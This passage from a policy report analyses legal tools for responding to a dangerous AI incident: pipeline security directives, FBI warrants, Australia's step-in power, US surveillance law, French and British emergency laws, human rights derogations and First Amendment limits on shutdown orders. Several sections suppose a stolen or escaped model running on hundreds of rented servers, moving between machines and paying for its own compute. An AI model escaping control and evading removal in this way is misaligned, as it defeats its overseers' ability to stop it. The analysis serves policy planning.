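A directive of this kind expires after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The board ratified the first directive on 3 July, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021). The board consists of senior officials from the same administration, so it is a weaker check than a court or a legislature.

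In August, GPA Midstream (2021) and six other trade associations complained to the TSA in a letter. They acknowledged that the agency had adopted some of their suggestions, but argued that a formal consultation would have revealed many of the directive's problems. They warned that operators might have to choose between obeying the directive and running their pipelines safely. The TSA's head had told senators that the urgency was based on further threat information, but the agency had not shared it with the companies that had to defend themselves. Operators could propose other ways to comply, but they did not know how the TSA would judge their proposals or what they could do if it rejected them.

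Later events largely supported the safety complaint, although an industry lobby has obvious reasons to dislike new rules. SecurityWeek gives the example of a requirement to quickly reset passwords on all industrial systems, which is far harder on equipment that controls a pipeline than on office computers. FCW's *TSA revises cyber rules for pipelines* (2022) reports that companies sent in more than 380 requests for exceptions, which overwhelmed the TSA's cybersecurity staff. The TSA made the problem worse by classing the directive as sensitive security information, which restricted what operators could show to the contractors and suppliers they needed to carry it out, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal (2022).

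The TSA relaxed some requirements in December 2021. In July 2022 it rewrote the stricter directive to focus on results and give operators more freedom in how to achieve them. The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism* reported that the agency also doubled the time for reporting incidents to 24 hours. These changes show that the agency listened, though a year late. But it kept renewing the emergency rules, and TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* took effect in July 2024, three years after the original. The agency did not propose a permanent regulation for public comment until November 2024.

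### Declaring a cyber emergency

Declaring an emergency does not necessarily give the state access to private computers. In April 2022, the ransomware gang Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies, disrupting tax collection and customs. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president. The country's emergency law let the government move money and buy equipment and services faster than usual, but it did not suspend constitutional rights or authorise officials to take over private networks.

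This was a modest and sensible use of emergency power, because the government's immediate problem was repairing its own systems. It did not make those systems safe at once, and on 31 May another gang attacked the public health service, which had to switch off its computers and go back to paper.

In April 2015, President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which lets the government freeze hackers' assets under IEEPA. It does not authorise anyone to enter a computer or delete malware, so the FBI still needed warrants to do either. Presidents of both parties have renewed it every year. Because hacking never stops, the emergency has no obvious end point, and neither would one declared over "AI threats" in general.

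### Comparing the models

| | Australia's step-in power | FBI warrants | Pipeline directives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Possibly hours, since ministers can agree orally | Weeks in the Exchange case | About three weeks, then ten for the stricter rules |
| Prior approval | The home affairs minister, plus the prime minister and defence minister before the Directorate acts | A judge who hears only the government | None outside the agency; a board of officials must ratify within 90 days |
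| Notice to those affected | A draft and 24 hours to comment, unless delay would defeat the purpose | Afterwards, if the FBI can reach them | Informal discussion with industry, but no public consultation |
| Duration | 20 days, renewable without limit | 14 days at most to carry out a warrant, but deletion is permanent | Usually a year, with repeated renewals |
| Remedy | Limited judicial review, and compensation if the state acquires property | A lawsuit after the event | A request for other measures, or a challenge in a federal appeals court |

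The FBI's model is the only one that requires an independent decision before the state acts. Australia's gives companies better notice, and its "unwilling or unable" condition gives a competent company the chance to keep officials out by fixing the problem itself. A better law would combine these features. It could let ministers act at once in a real emergency but require them to get a judge's approval within a day or two, with the company present.

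### When the system runs in many places

Suppose a stolen model is running on 400 rented servers in 12 countries. One American warrant could cover every server in the United States, which would be easier than getting a separate order for each. But an AI agent may be harder to remove than the web shells, which stayed where hackers had put them and responded to the FBI's command. The agent might move between servers and may have no back door for the FBI to use. Investigators might therefore want a warrant that describes the agent's files and lets them add new addresses as they find them. This would be faster, but it would weaken the Fourth Amendment's requirement that a warrant specify the place to be searched.

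Rule 41 would also be awkward to apply. An agent that pays for its servers has not necessarily damaged them, so prosecutors might have to rely on the provision about concealed locations. The right files could also be hard to identify, because if the model's weights were public, identical copies might be stored lawfully on thousands of other computers. Some of those copies might belong to defenders, as Hugging Face's did in July.

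Australia's power works best when the agent is running in a known building. The July proposals would treat data centres with as little as 1 megawatt of computing load as critical infrastructure, which Bloch and colleagues say would cover the vast majority of commercial sites. But each authorisation must specify what the Directorate may do and to which assets, so if the agent moved to another company's machines, the home affairs minister would need the other two ministers' agreement again. Oral approval makes this faster, but ministers are unlikely to examine each request closely if they are agreeing by telephone every few hours.

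A regulator can reach hundreds of companies at once. It could order every cloud provider to search for the agent's files and cancel its accounts, and the providers' own engineers would do the work. The pipeline directives suggest that such an order should specify the required result and leave the method to the companies. If the regulator told 400 hospitals to disable their AI tools by midnight, some would need an exception to keep patients safe, and its staff would have to answer those requests that evening. The companies would also need the technical details of the threat in a form they could share with their contractors.

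None of these powers can be enforced on a server abroad without another country's help, but such cooperation is possible. In August 2023, the FBI and police in six European countries took down Qakbot, a network of more than 700,000 infected computers. They took over the servers that controlled the malware and used them to send infected American computers a program that uninstalled the malware. The operation took long preparation and depended on the infected computers accepting instructions from a central point, which an AI agent that makes its own decisions may not have.

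## What surveillance could follow, and what does counter-terrorism law show?

Officials can't disconnect or delete a dangerous AI system until they find it. If a stolen model were running on 400 rented servers, investigators would want to know who owns enough chips to run it, who is renting them and where they are. They would also want to read what people had asked the model and see which machines had exchanged data with it. American law already lets the government collect much of this information without a warrant. After 11 September 2001, the government collected far more than the public or most of Congress knew.

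### When investigators need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, but for most of the past 50 years courts have held that getting a person's records from a business is not a search. This rule is called the third-party doctrine. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a bank customer had no protected privacy in his account records, and in 1979 that a caller had none in the numbers he dialled, because both had voluntarily given the information to a company. Investigators may still need a subpoena or a court order weaker than a warrant, but they do not have to show probable cause.

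*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) created the main exception. The FBI had obtained months of records showing which masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search that required a warrant. People can hardly avoid carrying a phone, and the records reveal where they sleep, worship and see a doctor.

In June 2026 the Court extended the exception in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had used a warrant to make Google list the phones within 150 metres of a Virginia credit union during one hour. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains that obtaining even such a short period of location history now counts as a search. But the justices did not decide whether a warrant can validly cover everyone in an area, and they left the third-party doctrine in place for bank records and dialled numbers.

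Under an emergency exception to these rules, police may search without a warrant if they reasonably believe that a life is in danger and there is no time to ask a judge for one. The exception could justify a great deal of surveillance in the first hours after an AI disaster, but it would be a poor justification for monitoring that lasted months.

### Chips and the people who rent them

A register of large chip clusters would show who could train a frontier model. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of that time, performs about 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, so the threshold was around 100,000 chips. The 400 servers in the example, at eight chips each, would have about 3,200 chips, too few to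 appear on the register. The register would therefore be more useful for finding the developer of a dangerous model than for finding a thief running a copy.

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report quarterly on their computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department never finished the rule. A future president could again seek such reports without a warrant under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if Congress keeps the act in force.

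Identity checks on cloud customers would help show who had rented the 400 servers. In January 2021 Trump ordered Commerce to propose such checks for foreign customers, and the department published its proposal in January 2024. Commerce's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, compared the checks with those other industries already make to prevent fraud and terrorist financing. Commerce had not finalised the rule by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and seems not to have done so since.

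The Bureau of Industry and Security has since acted against one group of customers. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know the centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries. Data centres must investigate their customers and those customers' indirect owners. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, and the bureau is taking public comments afterwards. The rule would not identify someone who rented servers in Texas through an American shell company.

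A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Two members of the House introduced it in June. Investigators can already subpoena a customer's name, address and payment details, since these are much like bank records. Under the bill, providers could alert investigators to suspicious customers they had not yet identified.

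Chip location data could reveal where the hardware is, but not who is using it or what it is running. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips they sell abroad, mainly to prevent smuggling to China. One method is to send a signal from a trusted server and time the reply. Signals in glass fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the signal takes 10 milliseconds to get there and back, the chip can be at most about 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it look closer.

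Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compared the signalling method with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signalling did. He also acknowledged that signalling has serious limitations. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

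In November, negotiators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence authorisation act. The committee version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give Commerce up to a year to impose the tracking requirement and would apply only to chips abroad, so it would do nothing to locate a rogue system in an American data centre. The government would not need a warrant, because tracking would be a condition of export. The intrusion on privacy would be small as long as the requirement covered only data-centre chips, since a server's location reveals little about anyone's life.

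### Conversations and traffic

Logs of conversations with a model could show who had asked it for help with an attack. They would also contain medical worries, legal problems, draft articles and confessions that have nothing to do with the incident. No federal law requires AI companies to keep all of these logs for investigators, but a judge can order a company to preserve them. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered it to keep even conversations that users had deleted, and OpenAI had to do so for more than four months.

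Investigators probably need a warrant to read chatbot conversations, since a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the government needs one to read emails held by a provider. Chatbot conversations are similarly private, but an email company carries a message to someone else, whereas an AI company's own product answers the user. Prosecutors might therefore argue that the user simply gave the company information, as a customer does with a bank. *Chatrie* makes that argument harder, because the Court doubted that people who click through terms of service are really choosing to share their data.

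A warrant might also cover far too many people. If a pathogen escaped and investigators asked every AI company for the accounts that had ever mentioned it, the list would include students, doctors and frightened parents. Police investigating a murder have similarly asked Google who had searched for a particular poison, and Just Security points out that *Chatrie* gave no indication whether such demands are lawful.

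Companies can sometimes hand over conversations without a legal demand. The Patriot Act of 2001 let communications providers disclose messages if they believe someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It is unsettled whether every chatbot company counts as such a provider. After a disaster, few companies would want to wait for a court order before disclosing conversations.

Traffic data records which machines exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content. An unexpected transfer of several hundred gigabytes might reveal a thief copying model weights. Agencies already have most of the powers they would want. A court order lets them collect traffic data in real time, and a judge must grant one if the government certifies that the data is relevant to an investigation. During a serious attack on a computer, they can start collecting up to 48 hours before getting the order. The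 Patriot Act also lets investigators intercept everything an intruder sends through a hacked computer, including the content, without a warrant if the computer's owner invites them to. Hugging Face could have invited the FBI to do this in July.

The government can also buy some of the data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, acknowledged in a letter made public in January 2024 that it bought internet traffic records, including records of communications between people inside the United States. *Chatrie* did not decide whether such purchases need a warrant.

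### The Patriot Act and the phone records

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. The House had passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Congress was uneasy enough about the Act to have 16 of its provisions expire on 31 December 2005.

Section 215 was one of them. It let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to order a business to hand over "any tangible things" sought for a terrorism investigation. The court meets in secret and normally hears only from the government. Previously, the FBI could use this court to get records from only four kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms, and needed specific facts linking the person the records were about to a foreign power. Public debate focused on whether agents would find out what people borrowed from libraries.

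The government already had a much larger programme, under which the NSA had collected Americans' phone records in bulk since October 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government persuaded the court that section 215, which covered records relevant to an investigation, authorised this collection. Government lawyers argued that all the records were relevant because terrorists' calls were somewhere among them and analysts could find the connections only by searching them all. Some phone companies then delivered nearly all their call records every day. The records showed the numbers, time and length of each call but not what people said, and the NSA kept them for five years.

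An analyst could start with a suspect's phone number and trace its contacts out three steps. If each number had 75 new contacts, the third step would reach 421,875 numbers (75 × 75 × 75). The rules required reasonable suspicion about the starting number. In early 2009, however, the NSA told the court that it had been automatically checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met that standard.

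Congress kept renewing section 215. In March 2006 it made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent and extended section 215 to the end of 2009, then extended it four more times, until June 2015. Many members did not know what they were extending. The administration prepared a classified summary for Congress, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to other members. Senator Ron Wyden knew about the secret interpretation but could not legally describe it. In May 2011 he warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out.

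They found out on 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a court order for Verizon's records. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked the order. The court wrote its first full explanation of the legal basis that August, seven years after it had first approved the collection.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, examined the programme with access to classified files. In January 2014, it reported that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years, the government had arguably used them to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. The board concluded, by three votes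 to two, that section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The two dissenters thought the government's interpretation of the law was reasonable and wanted to keep the programme with more safeguards.

A federal appeals court also found the collection unlawful in May 2015. Section 215 expired on 1 June, and the next day Congress revived it in the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection. Under the new system, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to a specific number. The NSA still collected more than 500 million records this way in 2017. In 2018 it deleted everything it had collected under the new system because some companies had sent records it had no right to receive, and it soon stopped using the system. The oversight board later reported that the system had cost $100 million over four years and had twice given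 the FBI information it did not already have.

Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal, and the narrower law from before 2001 came back into force. Investigations begun before that date could continue under Section 215.

The expiry dates forced Congress to vote in 2015 and ended the power in 2020. But for the first 12 years they had little effect, because most members of Congress did not know how the government was using the law. The "relevance" argument would be easy to adapt to an AI incident. If nobody knew which customer was running a stolen model, a government lawyer could argue that every cloud company's records were relevant to the search.

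### Surveillance after Section 702 expired

Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, partly to give a legal basis to wiretapping that President George W. Bush had secretly ordered after the September 11 attacks. It lets the government make American phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court doesn't approve each target; it approves general procedures for up to a year at a time. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

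When an American writes to one of those targets, the government collects the message too. FBI agents can search the database for that American without a warrant. They made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues because a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until their end dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The FISA court approved the latest set on 17 March, so collection can continue until March 2027. The Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, notes that Yahoo refused to comply after an earlier surveillance law lapsed in 2008, and that the court ordered it to do so.

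If Congress does nothing before then, the government will generally need a separate order for each target and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two Republican committee chairmen asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order could replace an expired law with a presidential decision, much as Bush's programme bypassed the law in force in 2001.

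The argument in Congress is mainly about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. Members had not been able to agree by late November. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before newly elected members arrived, while Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the renewal to the defence bill without a proper debate.

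After an AI incident, Section 702 would be useful against a foreign gang that was running a stolen model and using American email or cloud accounts. It would be much less suitable for an American model that had escaped on its own, because the government has to target a foreign person or group and a program is neither. An individual order would be no easier to get, because nobody could show that the system was working for a foreign power. Officials might respond by stretching existing law, as they did with Section 215, or by asking Congress for a new law.

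### Emergency laws in France and Britain

Gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian war. The law let officials search homes and confine people to a particular place without a judge's prior approval. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it lasted almost two years.

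A parliamentary review counted 4,292 searches and just over 600 house arrests by December 2016. Police found hundreds of weapons, and prosecutors opened many ordinary criminal cases. Only 61 cases concerned terrorism, and most of those were for praising it. Twenty were for taking part in a terrorist conspiracy, about one for every 215 searches. Most searches took place in the first few months, when officials could still surprise the people they suspected.

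Officials also used the powers against people who had nothing to do with the attacks. They put 24 environmental activists under house arrest before the Paris climate conference in December 2015. The government argued that police could not protect the summit and deal with violent protests while also looking for terrorists. After an AI disaster, a government could make the same argument about people protesting outside data centres.

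French courts imposed one limit that would matter in an AI investigation. In February 2016, the Constitutional Council ruled that police could search a home under the emergency law but could not copy computer data without a judge's permission. Parliament restored the copying power that July but required a judge to decide whether police could use the data.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, just after a new law had put weaker versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could still search homes, confine people to a town, close places of worship and set up security zones. A judge now had to approve searches beforehand, and both searches and confinement had to relate to terrorism. These measures were supposed to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021.

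On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, after debating through the night, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The Act let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let the home secretary ban people from mainland Britain without a trial. Roy Jenkins, then home secretary, called the powers draconian and unprecedented in peacetime.

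The UK's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 was meant to last six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for 26 years, until the Terrorism Act 2000 made many of the powers permanent. In 1983 a government-appointed reviewer, Lord Jellicoe, recommended removing "temporary" from the title because it was no longer convincing. By the early 1990s police had detained about 7,000 people under the legislation in connection with Northern Ireland and released more than four in five of them without charge. The Guildford Four were among the first people detained, and spent about 15 years in prison for bombings before the Court of Appeal quashed their convictions.

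### What defenders of these powers can show

A power may have worked even if it led to few charges, because police may detain someone to stop an attack or gather information. French ministers said the early searches disrupted networks and took weapons from dangerous people. This is plausible but hard to check, since nobody knows what those people would have done without the searches.

The same oversight board that found the phone records nearly useless reported in July 2014 that Section 702 had been valuable. In about 30 cases it was the first source to identify an unknown terrorist or plot. In 2009, for example, the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda email address in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi wrote to it for advice on making explosives. The FBI found him in Colorado before he could bomb the New York subway. The government also says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing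 relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). This shows how much officials use the program, though not how often the information changed what they did.

Elected legislatures also corrected some abuses. Congress ended bulk phone collection in 2015, and in 2024 it wrote the FBI's internal limits on searching Section 702 data into law. Agents now need a supervisor's approval to search the data for information about Americans, except when a life is in danger. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* cites a 2025 finding by the Justice Department's inspector general that the FBI had put all of these reforms into effect. Searches have fallen, which supports that claim, although much of the drop came before the 2024 law. Britain let its power to ban people from the mainland lapse in 1998, and France now requires a judge's approval for searches that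 officials once ordered themselves.

Defenders of surveillance therefore have a good case for monitoring identified targets, but a poor one for collecting everyone's records in the hope of finding a target. After an AI incident, it would be easier to justify demanding the accounts that contacted a known malicious server than demanding every customer's traffic. Reform often came late. The phone programme ran for more than 11 years before a leak revealed it to the public, and the leak probably did more to end it than all the earlier votes.

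### When a computer can read everything

In 2001 the government could collect more than its staff could read, which limited surveillance. AI weakens that limit considerably. Suppose investigators obtained a million chatbot conversations. An analyst who spent two minutes on each would need about 33,000 hours, or almost 17 years of full-time work. If the conversations averaged 1,000 tokens (the word fragments companies use to price their models), they would total a billion tokens. Having a model read them would cost $1,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

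The low price would help a real investigation, and it might spare some people's privacy if a program discarded irrelevant conversations before any official saw them. But the low price also makes old databases more revealing. A model could combine traffic records, payments and bought location data to describe a person's life, even though each dataset seemed fairly harmless when an agency got it. Existing safeguards may miss this. For example, the FBI counts its searches for particular Americans, but an analyst could ask a model to look for suspicious patterns in a whole database without naming anyone.

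Automated screening would also flag many innocent people. If a program screened 100 million users for ten attackers and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the innocent, it would flag about 100,000 innocent people. Human investigators would still have to check them, and during an emergency there would be pressure to suspend accounts or search homes before those checks were done.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants Congress to stop agencies from buying bulk data that they could not otherwise obtain, and to require law enforcement to get a subpoena or warrant to use such technology. It also points to the rules for census data, which let the government use the information only for the purpose for which it was collected. Under a similar rule, officials could search cloud records for an escaped model but could not keep them to look for tax evaders or undocumented immigrants.

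## Which rights limit emergency measures, and did they hold in the pandemic?

Human rights treaties and the US Constitution already set some limits on emergency measures, though a rule that officials may use cloud records only to find an escaped model would need a new act of Congress. The pandemic tested those limits when governments across the world closed businesses, confined people to their homes and tracked their phones. Courts and legislatures in several countries enforced the limits, but often months after the measures began.

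### Limiting a right and suspending it

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds more than 170 states, including the United States, Britain and Australia. China has signed but not ratified it. The United States ratified it on the understanding that American courts would not enforce it directly, so an American could not win a case on the Covenant alone. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, and people and companies can enforce it at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

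Even in ordinary times, governments may limit many of the rights in these treaties if a law allows it and the limit serves an aim such as public safety. For example, police can close the streets around a chemical leak. A derogation goes further and formally suspends some of the state's human rights obligations for a time. Article 4 of the Covenant and Article 15 of the Convention allow this only when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state must give its reasons to the UN or to the Council of Europe, which drew up the Convention. The Covenant also requires an official proclamation and forbids measures that discriminate solely on the basis of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin.

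A state can never suspend the right to life or the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal punishment, although the Convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. The Covenant also forbids suspending freedom of thought, conscience and religion, the right to recognition as a person before the law, and the ban on imprisoning people for failing to fulfil a contract.

None of these absolute rights would directly prevent a government from seizing a data centre, switching off a model or reading chat logs. Those measures mainly affect the rights to expression, privacy and property, which a state can suspend. (The Covenant contains no general right to property.) But a parliament could not respond to a disaster by punishing developers for training a model if doing so was legal at the time. Officials who cut off a hospital's network would also have to consider its patients'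 right to life.

The most detailed list of conditions is in the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985). Legal experts drafted the principles in Sicily in 1984. They are not binding, but they make a useful checklist:

- A law already in force must authorise the measure.
- The measure must meet a pressing need, and no less restrictive one would do.
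- Its severity, duration and area must be proportionate to the threat.
- It must not discriminate.
- It must end as soon as the emergency allows.
- People must be able to challenge it, and the legislature must review it promptly and regularly.

The state has to justify the measure, and its own view that the measure is necessary does not settle the matter.

### Could an AI incident justify a derogation?

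Under the Siracusa Principles, a threat to the life of the nation must affect the whole population and endanger people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of its institutions. Economic difficulties alone do not count. An AI incident that caused $1 billion in damage and hurt nobody would meet the damage threshold in California's AI law but would not justify a derogation, though a long power grid failure might.

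In *General Comment 29* (2001), an official interpretation of Article 4, the UN Human Rights Committee says that ordinary limits on movement and assembly are generally enough in a "major industrial accident", which is fairly similar to a major AI incident. Most major AI incidents would therefore give a state no good reason to derogate from those rights, though the committee did not consider a threat that spreads between computers.

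Deciding whether an emergency exists is harder when the danger has not yet caused any harm. The Siracusa Principles require an actual or imminent danger and rule out measures based on "apprehension of potential danger". The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) explains that a state need not wait for a disaster before acting. If a laboratory reported that a dangerous model had escaped but had not attacked anyone, a government could meet the European standard more easily. That standard is sensible for software that can spread within hours, but it also makes it easier for officials to exaggerate a threat.

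The European Court usually accepts a government's word that an emergency exists, and has let emergencies continue for years. But in 1969, the former European Commission of Human Rights rejected a claim of emergency that Greece's military rulers had made after their coup. In 2021, the Court found that Armenia had not shown that post-election protests threatened the life of the nation.

Judges have been stricter about what governments do once an emergency exists. After the September 11 attacks, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there had been an emergency, but agreed with Britain's highest court that detaining only foreigners was unjustified because British citizens could pose the same danger. An order like the one against Anthropic in June, which restricted only foreigners' access to two models,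 might fail before the Court for the same reason. The Court also demands stronger justification for emergency measures as an emergency fades.

### American courts and the end of easy deference

The US Constitution has no general procedure for suspending rights, so much depends on how far judges defer to officials. The classic case began in 1902, when the health board of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated against smallpox. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him $5, about $140 in 2020 dollars. The US Supreme Court upheld the order in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). It held that judges should overturn a public health law only if it has "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly invades constitutional rights. Judges could still intervene if officials acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what safety reasonably required.

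Early in the pandemic, many judges read *Jacobson* as a reason to defer almost completely. A chapter in a book edited by Cohen, Gluck and colleagues (2023) calls this the "suspension" standard and says the federal appeals court that covers Texas led the way. In April 2020, that court let Texas stop most abortions to save protective equipment and hospital capacity. The Supreme Court also twice refused to lift limits on worship, in California and Nevada, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

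The US Supreme Court then changed course in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020). New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, had limited religious services to 10 people in "red" zones and 25 in "orange" ones. Businesses he classed as essential, including acupuncturists and campgrounds, could admit any number. A large shop in Brooklyn might have hundreds of customers while a nearby church with 1,000 seats could admit only 10. On 25 November, the Court blocked the limits by five votes to four because they treated worship more harshly than comparable activities and were stricter than Cuomo had shown to be necessary. He had already moved the affected areas to a milder zone, but the majority wanted to prevent him from moving them back without notice.

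New evidence does not fully explain the Court's change of position, because Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg a month earlier. *From the Shadows* criticises the Court for deciding this and later pandemic cases through emergency orders, without oral argument and without considering the public health evidence. That is a serious fault, because officials will have to apply the ruling in the next crisis. But a full hearing might have left worshippers shut out for many more months.

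*Jacobson* is still good law for vaccination. Bexis (2025), writing on a lawyers' blog, thinks it survived the pandemic "pretty well" and cites a 2025 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states. Farber (2020) may be the most useful guide for a major AI incident, noting that judges in national security cases apply the normal constitutional tests but give substantial weight to officials' judgment. Under that approach, a government could act on uncertain evidence that a model is dangerous, but if it shut down one company's model and left a similar one running, it would have to explain why.

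The pandemic also led to an important court ruling on how to interpret old emergency statutes. In March 2020, Congress banned some evictions for 120 days. After that ban expired, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed a wider one in September and kept extending it. The agency relied on a 1944 law that allowed inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and "other measures" to stop disease from spreading between states. The final version of the CDC's ban covered at least 80% of the country, including between 6 million and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. Landlords who violated it could face a year in jail.

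In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the US Supreme Court ended the CDC's ban on evictions on 26 August 2021. The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's page on the case. The majority reasoned that the measures the law lists as examples all dealt directly with the disease, and that Congress would have spoken clearly if it had wanted to give the CDC such vast power. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, pointing out that the same law permits quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions.

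This reasoning would be a problem for officials who tried to stretch the words "other causes" in the emergency electricity law to cover an AI system. A judge who read those words as the Court read "other measures" would probably limit them to dangers to the power supply. But the CDC's ban had been in force for almost a year, with one three-day gap, before the Court stopped it, and a shutdown order could have most of its effect in far less time.

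### Would a shutdown order restrict speech?

If a model's code or outputs are protected speech, an order to shut down the model might be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone hears it. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has not decided how this presumption applies to AI models.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect First Amendment protection to differ for algorithms, weights and outputs. They think it probably covers the algorithms for training and running models, because engineers write, read and discuss them. Their main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without a government licence. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion, so the ruling is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher think weights are probably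 unprotected, since they are instructions to a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas. A critic could respond that a model cannot produce text without its weights, so a ban on the weights is also a ban on the text.

Model outputs have a stronger claim to protection. Mark and Scher doubt that a model has speech rights of its own, but a person who uses it to write a leaflet is still expressing an opinion. Readers also have rights. In 1965, the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post, although the foreign senders had no obvious constitutional rights. Lower courts have been cautious about chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech.

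If the order is an outright ban on speech, the government must prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It failed in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It succeeded in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A court order against releasing model weights would become just as useless once someone had posted them online.

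A licensing scheme can be easier to defend. According to Mark and Scher, it needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The June order against Anthropic had no public standard and no end date, so it would have been hard to defend under these requirements.

A shutdown order would be legally safest if it targeted what a model does rather than what it says. In 1986, the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop because prostitution was taking place there. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the state was not punishing the shop for their content. A government could make the same argument about a model that was breaking into hospitals. The argument would be harder to make if the model had explained how to make a pathogen, because the danger would then come from the words themselves.

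Even if judges treated the model as a speech platform, they might uphold the order. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban in the United States, where it had about 170 million users. The justices accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on those users. After a disaster, officials would have better evidence of harm than they had about TikTok, at least for the model responsible. Closing every chatbot would be much harder to justify, since it would also restrict the speech of people using models that weren't involved.

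### What governments did in the pandemic

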